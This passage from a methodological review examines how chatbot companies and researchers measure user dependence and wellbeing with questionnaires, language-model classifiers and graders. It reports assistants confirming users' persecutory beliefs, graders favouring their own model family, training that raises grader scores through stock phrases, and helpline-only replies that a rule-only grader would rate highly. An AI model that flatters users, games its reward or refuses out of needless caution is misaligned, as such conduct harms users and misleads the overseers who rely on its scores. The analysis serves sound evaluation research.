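The studies so far mostly used text from therapy, interviews or writing tasks. Chatbot companies have far more text, and some now use language models to estimate from it how many of their users are lonely, attached or dependent. A model's depression scoring can be based on a well-tested questionnaire, but questionnaires on AI dependence are only a few years old and do not all measure the same thing.

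### Scales of dependence

A scale that describes one chatbot user's dependence well may hardly describe another's, even if both are dependent in an ordinary sense of the word. For example, a paralegal might have ChatGPT check every email before she sends it and feel uneasy when she has to send one unchecked. A widower might tell a companion chatbot about his day every evening and miss it badly if the company shut it down.

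*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) measured emotional dependence with the Affective Dependence Scale, which psychologists developed for relationships between people. The scale covers intense longing for a partner, subordination to the partner, loss of autonomy and self-deception. A widower who uses ChatGPT might recognise some of this in himself, but a paralegal who doesn't long for it would score low.

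Phang and colleagues also used the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, whose 11 items follow psychiatric criteria for addiction, such as preoccupation, withdrawal and loss of control. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) object in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* that such scales place everyone on a single continuum of severity. Someone who uses a chatbot heavily to save time and someone who uses it to cope with loneliness could get similar scores.

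The LLM-D12, the scale that Tran and colleagues translated, measures these uses separately. Six items cover instrumental dependence, such as "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy," and six cover relational dependence, such as "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion." The two parts were related but distinct among 386 Spanish speakers and 387 Turkish speakers. In *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model*, however, Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026) had to drop the reversed item, which was about using the model solely as a tool.

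Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a high score on the LLM-D12 does not necessarily indicate a problem. The widower agrees that he shares details of his private life with the chatbot and treats it as a companion, but he could say the same about a pen pal. Of the three scales, only the addiction scale could give him a low score simply because he can stop whenever he likes.

### What a transcript could reveal

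A model reading the widower's conversations could detect that he shares private details, because he does so in the text. It could probably also detect that he treats the chatbot as a companion. But it could detect whether the conversations make him feel less alone, or less inclined to phone his sister, only if he mentions it.

The instrumental items are harder to score from a transcript. The paralegal's request for help with an email doesn't show whether she could have managed without it, and her unease occurs when the chatbot is closed, so the transcript doesn't capture it. One item is about losing track of time, and usage logs record how long she spent but not whether she noticed.

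Addiction is even harder to measure from transcripts because withdrawal happens while a person is not using the product. Someone who gives up a chatbot for two weeks, feels miserable and goes back to it leaves the same gap in the log as someone who went on holiday. A transcript could therefore show part of relational dependence, less of instrumental dependence and very little of addiction, unless users describe these things to the chatbot.

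### The OpenAI and MIT studies

Phang and colleagues, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, made the first large attempt to combine both kinds of evidence. They wrote 25 prompts called EmoClassifiers, each containing a question that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, dependence and self-esteem issues. If one of these is positive, the model also answers the related questions from a set of 20 narrower ones, such as whether the user prefers the chatbot to people for emotional discussions or whether the assistant uses a pet name.

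Some of the definitions are loose. For example, the classifier for distress when the chatbot is unavailable counts frustration as a sign of dependency whether the chatbot is down or otherwise fails to serve the user's purpose. A programmer annoyed with the chatbot could meet that definition, although the broad classifiers should screen out most such conversations.

Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of internal example conversations. They give no accuracy figures and present the results as descriptive statistics about groups, not as precise judgments of single conversations.

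The sample sizes need some untangling, because the research had several parts:

| Part of the research | Size |
|---|---|
| Preliminary comparison of text and voice | 398,707 conversations |
| Main analysis of ChatGPT use | Over 3 million conversations, about 36 million classifications |
| Heavy users whose conversations were mostly in English | About 6,000 people |
| Survey | 4,076 responses |
| Users with both survey answers and classifier results | About 400 people |
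| Randomized trial | 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished |

The two teams' joint post, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2025), reports nearly 40 million "interactions". This is probably the number of classifications, since the model answered about 12 questions about each of 3 million conversations.

The main analysis concerned Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Heavy users were those who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day of the study. They triggered every classifier more often than randomly chosen voice users did. Most heavy users still triggered most classifiers rarely or never, and emotional conversations were concentrated in a small number who triggered them in over half of their conversations.

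In the preliminary comparison, voice conversations triggered most classifiers three to ten times as often as text conversations. But in the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, text conversations triggered the classifiers for the assistant's messages more often than voice conversations did. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice. Even a perfectly accurate classifier could not have shown whether voice itself makes people more emotional, because people in the preliminary comparison chose which mode to use.

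### Classifier results next to people's own answers

The survey received 4,076 responses, but the comparison with classifier results used only the roughly 400 users who had answered it and also spoke mostly English to ChatGPT. The survey had 11 questions written for the study, such as whether people considered ChatGPT a friend and whether losing access would upset them. It did not include any of the three dependence scales.

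Phang and colleagues grouped these users by their answers and compared how often each group triggered the classifiers. People who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend had more conversations with signs of loneliness, dependence and the other broad themes. They also expressed affection and sought support more often. This is some evidence that the classifiers are valid, but the team reports no correlation coefficient, so we can't say how well a person's conversations predicted their answers.

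The comparison between heavy and randomly chosen users is less reassuring, because their survey answers differed only slightly, yet heavy users triggered some classifiers more than twice as often. Phang and colleagues single out three of these classifiers, which detect pet names, demands, and expressions of desire in ChatGPT's messages. The way the assistant talks can evidently differ a lot between groups of users who report similar feelings about it.

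Participants in the trial had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one type of topic (personal, impersonal or no set topic). Participants answered established questionnaires on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use, and the researchers ran the classifiers on their 31,857 conversations.

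People who reported more loneliness at the start showed more emotional cues in their conversations, and those who socialised more showed fewer. Phang and colleagues found no similar pattern for emotional dependence and problematic use. The classifiers therefore followed self-reported loneliness to some extent, but not the two questionnaires closest to what most people worry about. One possible reason is that the researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after the first week, when few participants may have had time to become dependent.

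The randomized topics provide a stronger test. Participants assigned personal topics triggered the classifiers more often than the other groups, as expected. But with time spent on ChatGPT held constant, they reported less emotional dependence and less problematic use than people with no set topic, and more loneliness. These differences disappeared at longer durations. Still, using emotional cues to measure dependence would have ranked these groups in the wrong order.

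Time spent using ChatGPT was associated with both kinds of measure. The heaviest users in the trial triggered the classifiers more often and also reported increases in dependence and problematic use. Part of this agreement could be an artefact of conversation length, because a single positive message in the trial was enough to mark a whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of messages, it will wrongly flag about 10 per cent of conversations with 10 relevant messages and 63 per cent of those with 100. When Phang and colleagues corrected for length, the heaviest users' scores fell somewhat, but the overall pattern remained.

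The trial provides little evidence on whether heavy use causes dependence, since participants chose how long to spend beyond the daily minimum. Those who used ChatGPT longest also tended to socialise less by the end than at the start (duration and change in socialising had a correlation of −0.22). On average, participants became less lonely over the four weeks, but the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

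### Severity ratings for 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, rated severity on a scale instead of using yes-or-no labels. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. They mainly studied disempowerment, which they define as a person coming to hold false beliefs, making value judgments that aren't her own, or acting against her values. Her values rarely appear in a transcript, so they rated the *potential* for each of these outcomes. They also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, including attachment to the AI and reliance on it.

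A small model first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe attachment means that the user's identity has become bound up with the AI, and severe reliance means that the user can't function without it. Opus had to judge this from a single conversation, in which "I can't get through my day without you" might come from someone in serious trouble or from someone exaggerating their thanks for help with a spreadsheet.

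Severe cases were rare. The most common severe form of disempowerment potential, distortion of the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, which covers crises and similar circumstances.

Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one severity level of the human rating. With only four levels, this is a lenient standard, and how lenient depends on which conversations the people rated. Here are two possible sets of 1,000 conversations, with the results for "models" that ignore the text and always give the same answer:

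| Human rating | Mostly harmless set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 250 |
| Mild | 30 | 250 |
| Moderate | 15 | 250 |
| Severe | 5 | 250 |
| Within one level if the answer is always "none" | 98% | 50% |
| Within one level if the answer is always "mild" | 99.5% | 75% |

A score of 95 per cent would be good in the balanced set, but in the mostly harmless set it would be worse than labelling every conversation harmless without reading it. When reporting the figure, Sharma and colleagues describe the sample only as an evaluation set, which isn't enough to tell how well the model did. They probably included more serious cases than a random sample would have, because a few hundred random conversations would contain almost none.

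Even with a balanced sample, the statistic doesn't support the reported rates. A model that rated every moderate case as severe would still be within one level but would greatly exaggerate the number of severe cases. For the 0.076 per cent rate, how often the whole procedure labels a harmless conversation as severe matters more. If it did so once in 1,300 conversations, false alarms alone could produce the entire rate. To rule this out with 95 per cent confidence, researchers would need to run the procedure on roughly 4,000 randomly chosen harmless conversations and find no false alarms.

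The severe cases are probably not all false alarms. The summaries describe conversations in which Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them, though a language model wrote these summaries too. The study also missed some cases, because its first filter removed about a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe.

Sharma and colleagues also found that disempowerment potential was more common when attachment and reliance were more severe, and they take this as support for monitoring both. But the same model rated all of these in each conversation, so bias shared across its ratings could explain part of the pattern.

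User feedback is a more independent source of evidence. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more thumbs-up than average. This shows that users' approval in the moment is a different measure from the model's assessment of what is good for them. The model's ratings could still be right, since people can enjoy advice that they later regret.

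### Overreliance on AI companions

Users of companion chatbots should provide clearer examples of dependence. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They left out histories that were only role-play. Their taxonomy has 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance and, separately, 35 kinds of harm. Three to five people coded each history turn by turn, and a code counted only if a majority agreed on it.

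At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63 per cent of histories but in only 9.8 per cent of users' turns. Just five histories contained 61 per cent of those turns. Coders found harm in 12 histories.

Several of the codes closely resemble items in the questionnaires, which makes it possible to see which items leave traces in a conversation. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between coders corrected for chance, and the best F1 score that any set-up of three open language models achieved when detecting the behaviour:

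| Questionnaire content | Turns | Histories | Alpha | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares private life (LLM-D12) | 608 | 35 | .71 | .85 |
| Treats the AI as a genuine companion (LLM-D12) | 457 | 58 | .73 | .70 |
| Feels less alone (LLM-D12) | 7 | 4 | .82 | 1.00 |
| Has less need to talk to others (LLM-D12) | 5 | 5 | .66 | 0 |
| Can't stop or cut down (addiction scales) | 1 | 1 | .53 | 0 |

Coders found hundreds of instances of things people do in a conversation, but almost none of feelings or habits that people would have to report. They identified only four of the 110 users as feeling less alone, but more may have felt that way, since it is an obvious reason to talk to a companion and few people would think to tell the companion. Nguyen and colleagues recognise this limitation and recommend usage records and self-report for measuring compulsive use and the displacement of human relationships.

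Of the 35 harms, 13 never occurred, including depression, isolation and social exclusion, and eight occurred once each. The alphas for such rare codes are hard to interpret. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and for a yes-or-no code the expected disagreement can't be much above one half. Coders who agree 76 per cent of the time can therefore have an alpha of at most about 0.53. But Nguyen and colleagues report 76 per cent agreement and an alpha of 0.82 for feeling less alone. The figures for 11 of the 14 behaviours conflict in this way. Nguyen and colleagues may have calculated the percentages only from turns where at least one coder had applied the code, and alpha from all turns.

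The meaning of the harm codes is also open to question. When a man told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, it asked for his name, and he was hurt and angry. It is reasonable to attribute those feelings to the chatbot. But Nguyen and colleagues also describe a woman who felt bad because a conversation with her chatbot had made her realise that she shouldn't have mocked her boyfriend's interests, which some people would call a benefit.

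The taxonomy includes dependence as both a behaviour ("emotional dependence") and a harm ("dependency"). Both are defined roughly as reliance on the chatbot for support or guidance, which becomes potentially problematic when excessive. The two codes occurred together 11 times, the most frequent pairing for emotional dependence. Because their definitions overlap, this co-occurrence is weak evidence that the behaviour leads to harm.

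The language models met the team's standard for 12 of the 14 behaviours in at least one set-up. But the test sets contained one positive turn for every four negative ones, and real cases can be much rarer in the full collection. Claims that the AI is irreplaceable, for example, appeared in only 16 of 12,726 turns. A detector for these claims with 90 per cent precision and 90 per cent recall on such a test set would wrongly flag 2.5 per cent of the negative turns. At that rate, it would find 14 of the 16 real cases in the full collection and raise about 320 false alarms. The real number might be lower because half of the negative test turns contained other overreliance behaviours, which made them harder to classify than ordinary conversation. Even if the detector made mistakes only on turns of that kind, it would raise about 60 false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues warn readers not to treat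 their precision figures as estimates for real use.

The people who donated these conversations had also answered a survey about their attachment to the chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues don't compare the codes with those answers, although doing so would test convergent validity with little extra work.

### Asking companion users about their wellbeing

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Participants reported how intensively they used chatbots, how far they used them for companionship and how much they disclosed to them. They also rated their own life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and social support. A language model only helped classify participants' short descriptions of their relationship with chatbots, so its errors could not have affected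 the wellbeing scores.

People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and those who did so a year later reported slightly lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues found no direct association between intensity at the start and later wellbeing after adjusting for initial wellbeing and use a year later (standardised coefficient −0.03). Heavier use a year later was associated with less time spent with other people in person (−0.17), which was in turn associated with lower wellbeing. Multiplying these two coefficients gives an indirect association of only about −0.02, but it was statistically significant. The results for companionship and disclosure were similar.

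Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that chatbots displace human company. The study doesn't establish that chatbot use came first, because it measured time with other people only in the second survey, together with current chatbot use and final wellbeing. People may instead turn to chatbots because they have lost touch with friends. Participants also reported everything themselves, so a low mood that day could have lowered their estimates of both their wellbeing and their time with other people.

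The survey nevertheless covers what the conversation histories left out. Coders found no instance of isolation in 114 histories, whereas Zhang and colleagues could ask people about belonging and how much time they spent with others. A quarter of the people who answered the second survey, 108 in all, had stopped using chatbots. A company that only monitors conversations has none to monitor once such people leave, whether they left because they felt better or worse.

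The survey is limited too, because 63 per cent of participants didn't return, and those who did had started with lower wellbeing on average. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but they couldn't adjust for differences they didn't measure. A survey also can't show what a chatbot said to someone before she began socialising less.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose a company wants to know how many of a million conversations show severe dependence, and the true number is 1,000. Its classifier, which is good by the standards of this literature, detects 90 per cent of those conversations and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others.

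The classifier correctly flags 900 real cases, but it also flags 4,995 harmless conversations, or 0.5 per cent of 999,000. Only 900 of the 5,895 flags, about 15 per cent, are therefore correct. If the company reported the flags as cases, it would overestimate the problem almost sixfold.

Now the company installs a new version of the model behind the classifier. Models do shift between versions, as the essay-marking audit found, and this one wrongly flags 0.3 per cent of harmless conversations instead of 0.5. The middle column below shows the result if users don't change at all, and the last column shows it if severe dependence doubles at the same time:

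| Per million conversations | Old version | New version, same users | New version, twice as many cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Real cases flagged | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 2,997 | 2,994 |
| All flags | 5,895 | 3,897 | 4,794 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 15% | 23% | 38% |

If the users stay the same, switching to the new, better classifier cuts flags by a third, so a chart of monthly totals would make users appear less dependent. Even if the number of real cases doubles, flags fall by 19 per cent, and the company might mistake this for a safety improvement.

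Reviewing a random sample of the flagged conversations could show that most were false alarms, if the transcripts contained enough evidence to judge. It would not reveal the 100 cases that the old classifier missed. It would also miss someone like the widower if he could no longer do without his evening conversations but had never told the chatbot so.

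## Using model-scored wellbeing to evaluate and train assistants

Companies also use language models to rate their own assistants. A grader, which is a language model given a written policy or rubric, rates a reply's warmth, its support for the user's wellbeing, or whether it encourages emotional reliance. Researchers can use the scores to rank assistants, and a company can hold back a new version until it scores high enough.

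The score can also serve as a training reward. The assistant writes several replies to the same message, the grader scores each one, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. After many thousands of rounds, any feature that raises the score becomes more common, whether or not it helps users. A weaker version of this effect occurs if a company keeps revising a model until it passes a release test.

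### OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT's default model responds to people in distress, including people who seem too attached to it. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a "taxonomy" of emotional reliance, a detailed guide to what such conversations look like and how the assistant should respond. The taxonomy distinguishes healthy engagement from patterns such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

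That definition describes a user, but the grader scores the assistant. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, a language model checks whether the output breaks the company's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment. The metric is called "not_unsafe". OpenAI reports three results for emotional reliance:

| Evidence | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grader, over 1,000 difficult conversations | Earlier GPT-5 | 97% of replies complied, up from 50% |
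| Clinicians, 507 replies | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |
| Estimate from recent ChatGPT use | Earlier GPT-5 | About 80% fewer replies that fell short |

Failures fell by 94 per cent (from 50 to 3 per cent) in the grader's scores and by 42 per cent in the clinicians' ratings. This gap doesn't show that the grader was too lenient, because the two comparisons used different older models. OpenAI's post doesn't report how often the grader and the clinicians agreed about the same replies, which readers would need to know to judge whether it was.

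The post reports that clinicians agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time about whether a reply was desirable, across all the mental-health topics they reviewed. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.42 to 0.54 if half the replies were undesirable, and 0.09 to 0.28 if a fifth were. Clinical opinion is therefore a rather unreliable criterion for these replies, and a grader could match one clinician well and another badly.

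The rise from 50 to 97 per cent may also partly reflect OpenAI's choice of conversations that were likely to provoke bad replies. Suppose two equally good models each mishandle 10 per cent of conversations, but different ones. On a test made up of the old model's failures, the new model would look far better. OpenAI doesn't specify which model's failures it used. The estimate from real use is less prone to this problem, and it also suggests a large improvement in compliance.

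OpenAI used the same taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance, so the grader's result mainly shows that the model learned the policy. None of the three results shows whether users became less reliant. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment, but it doesn't report whether this share changed after the update.

Emotional reliance became one of OpenAI's standard pre-release tests that autumn. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results as a "safe completion rate", on which Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in emotional-reliance tests for users under 18. OpenAI also trained Astra not to present itself to these users as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test sets change, so readers generally shouldn't compare these scores with those in earlier cards.

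### Anthropic's audit and its advice to others

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports an automated audit of broader qualities, with about 4,100 investigations per model. Two investigator models each work through roughly 2,100 scenarios with the assistant, and the audit scores its behaviour out of 10. One score, "good for the user", covers whether the assistant's actions broadly support users' flourishing. Others cover warmth, defined as a positive attitude towards the user by default, and support for users' autonomy. Mythos 5.1 scored below Claude Opus 5 on "good for the user" and on support for autonomy. It also scored lower on warmth than Mythos 5, which Anthropic counts as a regression.

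These investigations did not measure whether any user's life got better or worse, so "good for the user" is a judgment about what would probably help someone. The results also depend on which product a company tests. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, with another Claude model playing the user, the new model responded appropriately 60 per cent of the time on its own and 94 per cent with the instructions that Anthropic adds in its consumer app.

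In August 2026, Anthropic announced $5 million in grants for independent research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, it asks applicants to define their construct precisely, score separate dimensions as pass or fail, and report how well their graders agree with human experts. It also asks them to be open about how simulated users may differ from real ones, and lists "Circular AI-as-judge", where a model grades itself or a related model, as a common fault.

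This is good advice, and stricter than what most studies in this field have done. But a test could meet every item on the list without anyone measuring how users fare afterwards. The requirements that come closest to this are to cite evidence that the construct matters and to check simulated conversations against real usage where possible.

### Warmth, commitment and role claims from one call

Anthropic treats a loss of warmth as a step backwards, whereas researchers at Microsoft study warmth as a possible route to over-reliance. For *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026) wrote 38 scripts in which a distressed user gradually confides in a speech assistant. In the sixth message the user says that this feels different from talking to people, and in the seventh the user asks for something the assistant should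 decline. In 19 scripts the user wants an ongoing presence, such as a daily check-in, and in the other 19 the user wants the assistant to take on a human role, such as therapist. An OpenAI speech model answered every script once aloud and once in text.

GPT-4o then read each user message and reply as text. In a single call, it rated the reply's warmth from 0 to 3 and decided whether the reply made a parasocial commitment (agreeing to be a continuing presence in the user's life) and whether it claimed a role. These are the results for the final replies:

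| | Spoken replies | Text replies |
|---|---|---|
| Parasocial commitment | 58% | 63% |
| Role claim | 58% | 63% |

The two rates are the same within each condition, at 22 of 38 spoken replies and 24 of 38 text replies. This is odd, because only half the scripts asked for each behavior. At least six spoken replies (22 + 22 − 38) and ten text replies (24 + 24 − 38) must have received both labels, and the labels may have coincided completely. That could be accurate, since an assistant that agrees to be someone's therapist may well promise to be there for them too. But GPT-4o produced both labels in one answer, so the first may also have influenced the second. Scoring the same 76 replies again with separate calls would help distinguish these explanations.

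Kim and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.821 with human raters, but this comes from an earlier study whose grader they adapted, so it doesn't establish how well their own prompt works on their own replies. In their own check, two colleagues rated the warmth of 30 recordings and hardly agreed on the level (an ICC of 0.13). The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.50 with GPT-4o's warmth scores for the conversations, but the recordings came from the 15 conversations GPT-4o had scored lowest and the 15 it had scored highest, and leaving out the middle usually inflates a correlation. Nobody checked the commitment and role labels in this way.

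The most useful finding is that the wording became warmer over the conversation, but the voice in the final reply was faster, lower and quieter than at the start. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a less warm voice, though a low, quiet voice can also sound gentle. Either way, a grader that reads only the transcript can't detect the change. The scripts involved no real users, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians still need to assess the replies.

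### Companions rated by the other party

In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026) draw on attachment theory, which describes how people differ in their fear of rejection and discomfort with closeness. They gave 32 models a 36-item questionnaire about these tendencies, although the study of 25 models suggested that a model's questionnaire results may not predict how people experience it. They also built ECBench, a benchmark in which two parties talk as friends or as a couple about a worry, a shared task, a conflict or a social problem.

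The benchmark has 11 ratings, each from 1 to 5. Whoever started the conversation rates how understood and safe they felt, whether they would continue, and how satisfied they were. A separate model judge rates seven other qualities, such as support and engagement. Human annotators assess a random subset of conversations.

Zhou and colleagues call the first four ratings "participant experience", but the participant can be a person or another language model. A person's rating of 4 for feeling understood is a self-report, while the same rating from a model is a judgment about a text it has just helped write. Averages that combine the two would be hard to interpret.

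DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher on the benchmark when a prompt gave it a "preoccupied" style, which combines fear of rejection with a desire for closeness. Its overall score rose from 3.87 without special instructions to 4.34. Its score for support rose from 3.75 to 4.75, and its score for whether the other party would continue rose from 4.04 to 4.30.

A companion that acts as if it fears losing the user is close to what OpenAI's policy is meant to prevent. ICTworks, a site about technology in international development, reports that Anthropic's suggested grant topics include whether replies favour continued interaction over the user's interests. ECBench, by contrast, counts willingness to continue as a mark of quality. Both could be right about the same conversation, since it may be pleasant now but harmful as a habit. But training on one of these scores would produce a different assistant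 from training on the other.

### Graders that favour their relatives

When a model grades its own replies higher than other models' replies, it may be biased, or its replies may be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate these explanations with human ratings of the same replies. Leaving out a term for the quality being rated, their model is

grader's score = leniency + β × human score + γ (if the reply is its own) + λ (if it comes from a related model).

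The coefficient β measures how closely the grader follows people's ratings, γ measures its bias towards its own replies, and λ measures its bias towards models from the same family. In one illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If two replies both have a human score of 0.5, the grader gives 0.40 to another model's reply and 0.65 to its own. If its own reply instead has a human score of 0.2, the grader gives it 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.41, almost the same as the 0.40 it gives the other model's better reply. Anyone who saw only the grader's scores would conclude that the replies were about equally good and that the grader was fair.

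Nine models answered 596 prompts and graded the answers, and three trained people also rated every answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher scores to their own answers, and to those of related models, than the human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers.

The human ratings were noisy, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, although Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that alpha is low partly because most answers received similar scores. With noisy ratings, the regression corrects for only part of the real difference in quality. The uncorrected part looks like self-bias if a model's answers really are better, and like bias against itself if they are worse. That could explain some of the contrast between the strong models and Llama 3 8B. But GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured its own answers, and it is unlikely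 to have written the best ones.

Anthropic tested for a related bias in Mythos 5.1 by having it grade transcripts of bad behaviour, telling it that either Claude or another company's model had produced them. The Claude label made scores more lenient by 0.1 points out of 10. Because the transcripts were identical, this difference isolates the label's effect. The test doesn't measure whether the model prefers phrasing like its own when nobody tells it who wrote the text.

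These studies covered question answering, summarising and misconduct, not emotional support, so the size of the bias in wellbeing scores is unknown. A model's bias towards its whole family can distort a ranking of assistants from different companies. It cancels out when a company uses one of its own models to compare two of its assistants, because it adds the same amount to both scores.

### How training can raise the score without helping the user

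Even an unbiased grader rates a reply before anyone knows how it will affect the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says he prefers talking to AI. The assistant says it is there to add to what people give him, not to replace them, and asks what makes talking to it easier. If the widower who talks to his companion chatbot every evening got this reply, its score would be the same whether he then phoned his sister, felt rebuffed and talked to nobody that night, or answered the question and chatted for another hour.

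A simple model shows why this matters more once a company trains on the score. Let V be how much a reply helps, and S the surface signs of a helpful reply, such as a sentence about the value of friends. The grader can't fully separate them, so its score is V + S. Suppose the effect on later wellbeing is V − 0.3S, because stock phrases make some people feel dismissed. Before training, V has a standard deviation of 1, S has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. The score then correlates 0.82 with the effect on wellbeing, which most researchers would consider excellent validity.

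Stock phrases are easier to learn than good judgment, so suppose training raises S by 1 and V by only 0.25. The average score rises by 1.25, but users end up slightly worse off, because the average effect on wellbeing changes by 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05. If the phrases were harmless, wellbeing would rise by 0.25, a fifth of the gain in the score. The correlation in the validation study was 0.82 despite this problem because the replies in that study differed little in S. Researchers would have to validate the score again on the trained assistant's replies.

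These numbers are invented, and training might improve V much more than this. The clinicians who preferred OpenAI's new replies would probably have noticed if the improvement were only stock phrases. But they too judged replies, so their ratings don't show what happened to users.

In *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) measure whether assistants solve problems and make decisions for people in counselling conversations instead of helping them think. Trained reviewers matched the experts' codes 78.8 per cent of the time. Five assistants had similar risk scores, between 0.52 and 0.61 out of 1 for single messages. Badawi and colleagues say they measure patterns in replies and "not user-level atrophy itself", because they have no data on users over time.

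An assistant trained to lower this risk score would probably give less direct advice and ask more open questions. This might help someone who wants to work out why she keeps quarrelling with her mother, but it could be a poor response to someone who asks whether to stay in the house tonight with a violent partner.

### Measuring the replies and the users

Finding out whether training assistants on wellbeing scores helps users requires experiments that score the replies and also follow the users. Phang and colleagues' ChatGPT trial did both, but it didn't compare assistants trained to different scores. Anthropic research in 2025 found that the feelings users express become more positive over a conversation. That change is closer to a user outcome than a rating of the reply is, but it is measured from the same transcript and only until the user leaves.

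A direct test would randomly assign people to the old or the new version of an assistant for a month or more, then give them questionnaires on dependence and wellbeing. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, researchers would need about 1,570 people to finish in each group, whereas Phang and colleagues' trial had 981 people in total.

Recruiting ordinary users would not work, though. If 0.15 per cent of users are heavily attached, and the new version improves their wellbeing by half a standard deviation but affects nobody else, the average improvement is 0.00075 standard deviations. The trial would need participants who already use the assistant for emotional support. A company might hesitate to deny them an update it believes is safer. It could mostly avoid this problem by giving everyone the update in random order over a few weeks, but the trial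 would then measure only short-term effects.

### Detecting specified bad behaviour

Developers can reasonably reply that they don't need to measure a psychological construct to forbid a behaviour. An assistant shouldn't tell a lonely teenager that it is better than her friends, and a grader can check whether it did. Careful readers can tell from the text whether the reply broke the rule, and their agreement is then the criterion.

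This defence is strongest when the content of a reply is dangerous in itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) measures how often the model gave the intended safe response in simulated high-risk conversations, and reports a 50 per cent improvement in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. We can see why an assistant should not give a suicidal person instructions for self-harm without a theory of wellbeing. Emotional reliance is a harder case, because a warm reply that helps one person may deepen another's attachment.

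The defence supports some claims better than others:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The new version breaks a rule less often in a test | Trained readers agree with the grader about replies from both versions |
| It breaks the rule less often in ordinary use | The same check on a random sample of real conversations |
| Breaking the rule makes users more dependent | A study that measures users' dependence |
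| The new version improves users' wellbeing | A randomized comparison that measures users' wellbeing |

Only the first two are claims about behaviour. Even these require checking the grader on replies from both versions, because training can change the grader's error rate. Suppose both versions break a rule in 20 per cent of replies. The grader detects 90 per cent of the old version's violations but only 40 per cent of the new version's, because training has led the new version to add a reassuring sentence about friends. The measured rate falls from 18 to 8 per cent, although the real rate hasn't changed.

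A grader that checks only for forbidden behaviour gives full marks to an assistant that ends every conversation about loneliness by giving a helpline number. Anthropic therefore asks grant applicants to count unnecessary refusals as failures too. That makes the test fairer, but someone still has to decide how much comfort a chatbot should give a lonely person. They can't decide that with a rule about replies unless they also have evidence about what happens to the people who receive them.

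## Corrections and checks that have been tested

With a few dozen completed questionnaires, researchers can correct some errors in a model's scores. For example, they can find that a model rates everyone too high and estimate by how much. Other errors require a larger sample, separate prompts or deliberately altered texts.

### Correcting offsets

The 880 raters in Baihan Lin's depression study disagreed about whom to flag mainly because their offsets differed. To find out how much of this disagreement a clinic could correct, Lin used the PHQ-8 answers of only 40 randomly chosen participants to select raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 and reset their thresholds. He then tested the new thresholds on the remaining participants. He repeated this with 200 random samples.

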